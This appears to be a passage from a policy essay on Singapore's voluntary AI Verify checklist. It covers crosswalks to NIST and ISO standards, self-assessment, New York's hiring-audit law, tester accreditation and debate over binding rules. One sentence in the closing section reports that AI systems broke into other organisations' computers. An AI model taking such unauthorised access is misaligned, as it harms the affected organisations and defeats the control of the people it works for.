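NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) applies the framework to generative AI and suggests specific actions. IMDA matched these actions to the new checklist in a crosswalk dated 28 May 2025, the day before it released the checklist. This crosswalk uses the current numbering and is far more detailed, with 212 rows.

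The first row matches action GV-1.1-001 to process 8.3.1. In the action's code, GV stands for govern, 1.1 is the subcategory and 001 is the action number. The action is to align the development and use of generative AI with applicable laws, including those on privacy and copyright. Under process 8.3.1, a company shows that its data practices comply with data protection, copyright and intellectual property rules.

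The match is good but incomplete. Suppose the bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a loan has no early-repayment fee. This might break consumer protection law, which falls under NIST's action. But the bank could still truthfully answer "yes" to 8.3.1, because the problem doesn't involve how the bank handles data.

Other matches are much looser. IMDA matches process 9.10.1, on getting feedback from users and other outsiders, to 19 NIST actions. If the bank runs one customer survey and ticks "yes", the crosswalk could make the bank appear to have dealt with all 19.

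Each of the 212 NIST actions in the crosswalk has at least one match in AI Verify, but IMDA cites only 58 of the checklist's 112 processes. It cites none of the twelve on reproducibility and only one of the nine on human agency and oversight. A company that has completed AI Verify therefore has a starting point for each NIST action, while one that has followed the NIST profile may still have about half of AI Verify to do.

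### ISO/IEC 42001: a standard with certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. An outside body can audit and certify this system. EnterpriseSG, the agency that promotes Singaporean businesses, leads a national accreditation programme for the standard, according to its *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). AI Verify offers no such certificate. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, so a company can hold one without having shown that any particular model is accurate or fair.

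AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the checklist to the nine groups of controls in Annex A of the standard. Some matches are straightforward. The controls on informing interested parties correspond to AI Verify's transparency items, and those on data quality and provenance mainly to data governance.

But three of the nine groups (policies, resources and the use of AI systems) are mapped only to items under the twelfth heading, which IMDA later dropped. Much of the content of those items seems to have moved to accountability, which may help explain why that principle's list grew so much. Process 9.1.1 now covers an AI policy and its regular review. Outcome 9.12 begins almost exactly like a NIST subcategory on keeping an inventory of AI systems, then adds the resources that ISO lists in Annex A: data, tooling, computing and people. A company can therefore still find evidence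 for these ISO controls in AI Verify, but not by following the 2024 table.

The table also leaves out the main body of the standard. A separate crosswalk on the NIST website cites clauses 8.2 to 8.4, on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. An auditor would examine these clauses as well as the controls in Annex A, so even matching the annex perfectly would not prepare the bank for the whole audit.

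### What a crosswalk is good for

Crosswalks are useful because a company can collect evidence once and use it in several markets. If the bank follows process 8.2.1 and documents where its chatbot's data came from, it can use the same record for seven actions in NIST's profile and for ISO's control on data provenance. West, Hubbard and Friedman, who compared the three frameworks for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, also see them as complementary, with contributions ranging from risk management to system testing and formal certification.

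When IMDA released the 2025 crosswalk, AI Verify Foundation cited Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, as saying that the mapping would make it easier for businesses to meet "their AI safety obligations in both countries". But AI Verify and the two NIST documents are voluntary, so they create obligations only where a contract or another rule refers to them.

NIST lists both AI Verify crosswalks on its website, but its *Crosswalk Documents* warns that a listing doesn't mean NIST endorses the other framework or that the crosswalk fully covers either one. NIST staff check that a submission reflects NIST's framework accurately, but not how well any company has carried out the matched steps.

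A crosswalk is therefore most useful as an index. It can help the bank's American customer find the right file, but the customer still has to read it, because matched items may differ in scope or strictness, as the example of the repayment fee shows, and the bank may have done the work badly. The match to NIST's guidance would look the same even if the bank had tested the chatbot with only 30 easy questions.

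### A proposed standard for the tests themselves

Singapore is also trying to get countries to agree on how to test generative AI. It has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red-teaming and builds on the AI Verify toolkit and IMDA's starter kit. EnterpriseSG and IMDA expect the standard to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, which no crosswalk can do. Singapore is offering its own methods for others to adopt, after mostly adapting its checklist to other countries' documents so far.

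The project began on 12 September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. The international committee responsible for AI standards had the project on the agenda for its April 2026 meeting in Singapore, where the organisers expected more than 250 experts and over 35 national bodies.

Companies can't yet use it as an international standard, although EnterpriseSG and IMDA called it a new one. ISO lists it at stage 20.00, which means the project is approved and registered but still under development, and notes that a working group has prepared a draft. The planned document is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that aren't ready for a full international standard. It will cover only systems that take text prompts and produce text, so it would apply to the bank's chatbot but not to its loan model.

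## Whether voluntary self-assessment can justify trust

The official case for AI Verify depends on three claims:

1. Companies win customers and partners by showing that their AI is responsible, so they have a reason to test it.
2. A common checklist turns a vague promise of responsible AI into statements that other people can check.
3. Customers and the public can see the results and act on them.

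If all three are true, voluntary testing improves what companies do and gives outsiders a reason to trust them. MCI (2023), then the communications ministry, made a version of this argument to Parliament. It said companies could use AI Verify to "objectively validate" how their systems perform and then share the reports, and unions could use it in discussions with employers about AI at work.

### Who takes part

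A company that expects good results has a reason to take part. If the hypothetical bank's loan model refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in every group, reporting this may help the bank win business. But if the model refuses 10% in one group and 40% in another, the bank can drop the assessment without its customers ever knowing that it started.

Economists have an answer to this, known as unravelling. Suppose five lenders have gaps of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points between groups, and customers assume that a lender without a report has the average gap of all the lenders without one. That average is 6 at first, so the lenders with gaps of 2 and 4 publish their reports. The average among the other three is then 8, so the lender with a gap of 6 publishes too, followed by the lender with a gap of 8. Only the lender with a gap of 10 doesn't publish, and customers can guess that its gap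 is the largest.

But this works only if customers can tell why a company hasn't published a report. A lender without a published AI Verify report may have had bad results, but it may also use another framework, keep all its tests private or never have heard of AI Verify.

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation don't appear to have published how many assessments companies have completed or made public. When a member of parliament asked in 2023 how the government would get platform companies to join the Foundation, MCI named one early user of AI Verify, the hiring service X0PA, but gave no total. The Foundation's *AI Verify users* page presents seven stories from six organisations, including Dell, IBM and Singapore Airlines, but companies with poor results are unlikely to volunteer for it. The Future of Privacy Forum wrote in 2023 that AI Verify would probably need wider recognition and adoption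 to succeed. Without a count, it is hard to tell how widely companies have adopted it.

The checklist can still do some good even if the results stay private. If the bank finds the gap between 10% and 40%, retrains the model and tells nobody, its applicants are better off. Self-testing makes this easier because the bank's data and model never leave its own computers. But I don't think this gives outsiders a reason to trust the bank, since they can't know it happened.

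### Marking one's own work

A completed checklist makes a company's claims more specific. An outsider could check whether the bank keeps the log described in process 3.4.1, but would struggle to check a statement that the bank "uses AI responsibly". Someone still has to check the specific claims, however. Under AI Verify, the bank grades itself, chooses its fairness measure and may answer "N/A", and there is no pass mark.

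A comparable American scheme had vaguer promises and no checklist. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each was met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model.

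These scores measure disclosure, so a zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have good reason not to publish its security measures. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met them, and AI Verify does this for every process. They also recommend that companies report publicly on what they did, for example six months after signing. AI Verify does not require this, so a company could complete all 112 items and leave the public no better informed than the White House signatories did.

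Outside auditors can use the same checklist, which is the best reply to the complaint that companies are grading themselves. Resaro, a testing firm, tested a search assistant for Singapore Airlines in partnership with IMDA. An outside tester is less likely to overlook a fault out of pride or habit. But a client that chooses the scope and owns the report can still exclude a worrying system from the test or withhold the report.

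### What happened when New York required publication

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, goes much further than AI Verify. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results, though it sets no limit on how biased a tool may be.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

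The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers the tools they do use. For example, the law covers a tool if its score counts for more than any other criterion, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. When a company publishes nothing about AI Verify, it is at least as hard to tell what that means.

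The audits that employers published report impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates, and nearly all the ratios were above the four-fifths mark of 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio can help someone suing the employer for discrimination, so a lawyer might well advise keeping it private.

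Incomplete data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and four of them advanced, the true rate for women would be 46 of 120, or 38%, and the ratio would fall to 0.77. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 of the New York audits and found that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule in this way. The bank would face the same problem with process 7.1.1 if many borrowers had left a question blank.

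Even the city's own reviewers missed problems. For a December 2025 audit, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential instances of non-compliance, where the city agency had found one. If officials responsible for a law can miss that much, an ordinary loan applicant is unlikely to spot problems in an AI Verify report.

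New York's experience applies only partly to Singapore. Employers in New York had legal reasons to hide bad results, and those reasons may be weaker in Singapore. The students' sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. For both reasons, we can't use their findings to estimate what share of AI Verify users suppress their reports. But New York required both an outside auditor and publication, and readers still saw a small and probably flattering selection of results. AI Verify requires neither, so I see no reason to expect its users to disclose more.

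Singapore may eventually give the public easier-to-read "nutrition labels" for AI applications. Teo has announced a study of these labels, which would state what an application can do, what it is for and what its limits are, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. For now, IMDA's transparency guidelines for chatbots are voluntary, as MDDI, the renamed communications ministry, has confirmed.

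### Other laws and the case for waiting

A loan applicant can rely on more than AI Verify. Singapore's data protection law applies to a bank whether or not it completes a checklist, and MCI directed complaints about banking to the Monetary Authority of Singapore. In July 2026, MDDI gave the example of employers, who will have to meet the fair-hiring requirements of the coming Workplace Fairness Act even if software selects the candidates.

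This is a good reply to the objection that a voluntary framework leaves companies free to do as they like, but it is less helpful to an applicant who doesn't suspect anything. Someone who receives a form letter can't see that the model refuses four times as many creditworthy people from her group, so she has little reason to complain.

The government's other argument is that the tests are immature, which matters because a bad test is harder to remove once it is in law. In February 2026, when asked how it would audit AI models for compliance with Singapore's guidance, MDDI replied that testing standards were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured.

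I find this persuasive against compulsory thresholds but much less so against compulsory disclosure. The state could require the bank to publish which tests it ran and the results without deciding what result is good enough. MCI also called technical standards "nascent" in 2023, and the argument that they are too immature gets weaker if nobody says what would make them mature.

New York's experience shows that a disclosure rule also needs careful drafting. It would have to define clearly who must publish. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository and a standard format. They also recommend preserving old audits, having seen employers replace the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

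### Industry's part in the scheme

Companies that sell AI help to run the Foundation, the organisation behind the checklist, as premier members. The Foundation had about 200 members in all by 2025. IBM, a premier member, is also the subject of one of the seven user stories.

Members may favour checks they already pass. There is a precedent in New York, where industry lobbying influenced which hiring tools the law covers and helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite.

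A regulator can't write useful tests without help from people who have run them. IMDA intended the pilot version partly to collect industry's practices and measurements as material for international standards. The checklist and the software are also public, so a critic can look for missing or weak items. But the checklist doesn't show which members asked for which changes, and that information would be more useful than the membership list.

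### Bringing in outside testers

In February 2025 the Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. Each application had to be in use or close to it, and someone other than its builder or user had to test it. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff, and five served people outside it.

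Each organisation decided which risks mattered most to it, and the testers designed measurements for some of those risks. MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, chose impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, much as New York requires. Most organisations were more concerned about accuracy.

Changi General Hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended how to monitor each patient. Its tester, Softserve, compared the final recommendation with a doctor's. It also checked the facts that the model had extracted against a correct list, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline. These extra steps show where an error began. For instance, if the model misreads the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, the recommendation may be wrong even though the application follows the guideline correctly.

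Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Fourteen testers used language models to judge answers and 13 used human reviewers, often to check the models' judgments. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, too few to rule out rare failures.

The pilot is good evidence that outside testing is practical. It does not show whether the 17 applications were any good, because IMDA and AI Verify Foundation did not ask to see the results. The Foundation also limited the pilot to technical tests and excluded "process compliance", which makes up most of the AI Verify checklist. An outside tester of this kind would examine the bank's chatbot, but would not check whether the bank's committee met or whether its loan officers could overrule a refusal.

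Several participants asked for a way to recognise competent testers, and Teo announced one on 18 May 2026. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026) reports that businesses had trouble identifying capable firms because nobody had defined a qualified AI tester.

The Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme checks a firm's technical competence against guidance such as IMDA's starter kit. The Foundation also considers the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and expects the firm to commit to doing business in Singapore, which has more to do with building a local industry than with good testing. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

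On 14 October 2026, AsiaOne named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the 2025 pilot, which may reflect how few firms have the experience. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, encouraged others to apply and stressed that each firm's accreditation covers particular kinds of testing.

Accreditation should make it easier for the bank to avoid an incompetent tester, but it doesn't certify the systems that an accredited firm tests. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that a test covers only agreed risks at one point in time. If the bank changed its chatbot the following week, the result would no longer describe it.

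The programme's published terms do not require an organisation to use an accredited tester, or any tester. The bank would still decide whether to commission a test and whether to publish the results. The programme is also for firms that test generative AI, so it does not cover the loan model, which can harm applicants more than the chatbot can.

### The debate over stronger rules

Members of parliament repeatedly asked in 2026 when voluntary guidance would become compulsory. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards for AI agents in high-risk sectors. MDDI named no trigger and said it would keep monitoring how each sector used the agents. In July, it said regulation would depend on how a company used the technology, what harm might result and whether existing measures dealt with that harm. When asked in August about compulsory requirements for high-consequence uses,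 it referred the questioner to the July answer.

Teo went further on 17 September, after several AI developers disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. She compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations give passengers the confidence to board. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). She cited AI Verify as part of the work already under way.

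A company using AI Verify can choose not to test a system it has doubts about, or wait for the results before deciding what counts as acceptable. An airline can't do either when it inspects its aircraft for cracks.

On 2 October Teo wrote that frontier AI companies' safeguards against misuse were important but insufficient. She added that actions with a bigger potential impact need stronger safeguards and more human oversight (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). Four days later, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering such measures. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption grows* (2026) reported that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament on 4 November that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards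 for AI agents with industry, regulators and other countries.

Much of this debate concerns agents, so it may not affect the bank's loan model. A binding rule for that model might well come instead from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk in finance. MDDI said in July that such guidelines may start out as advice and inform later policy.
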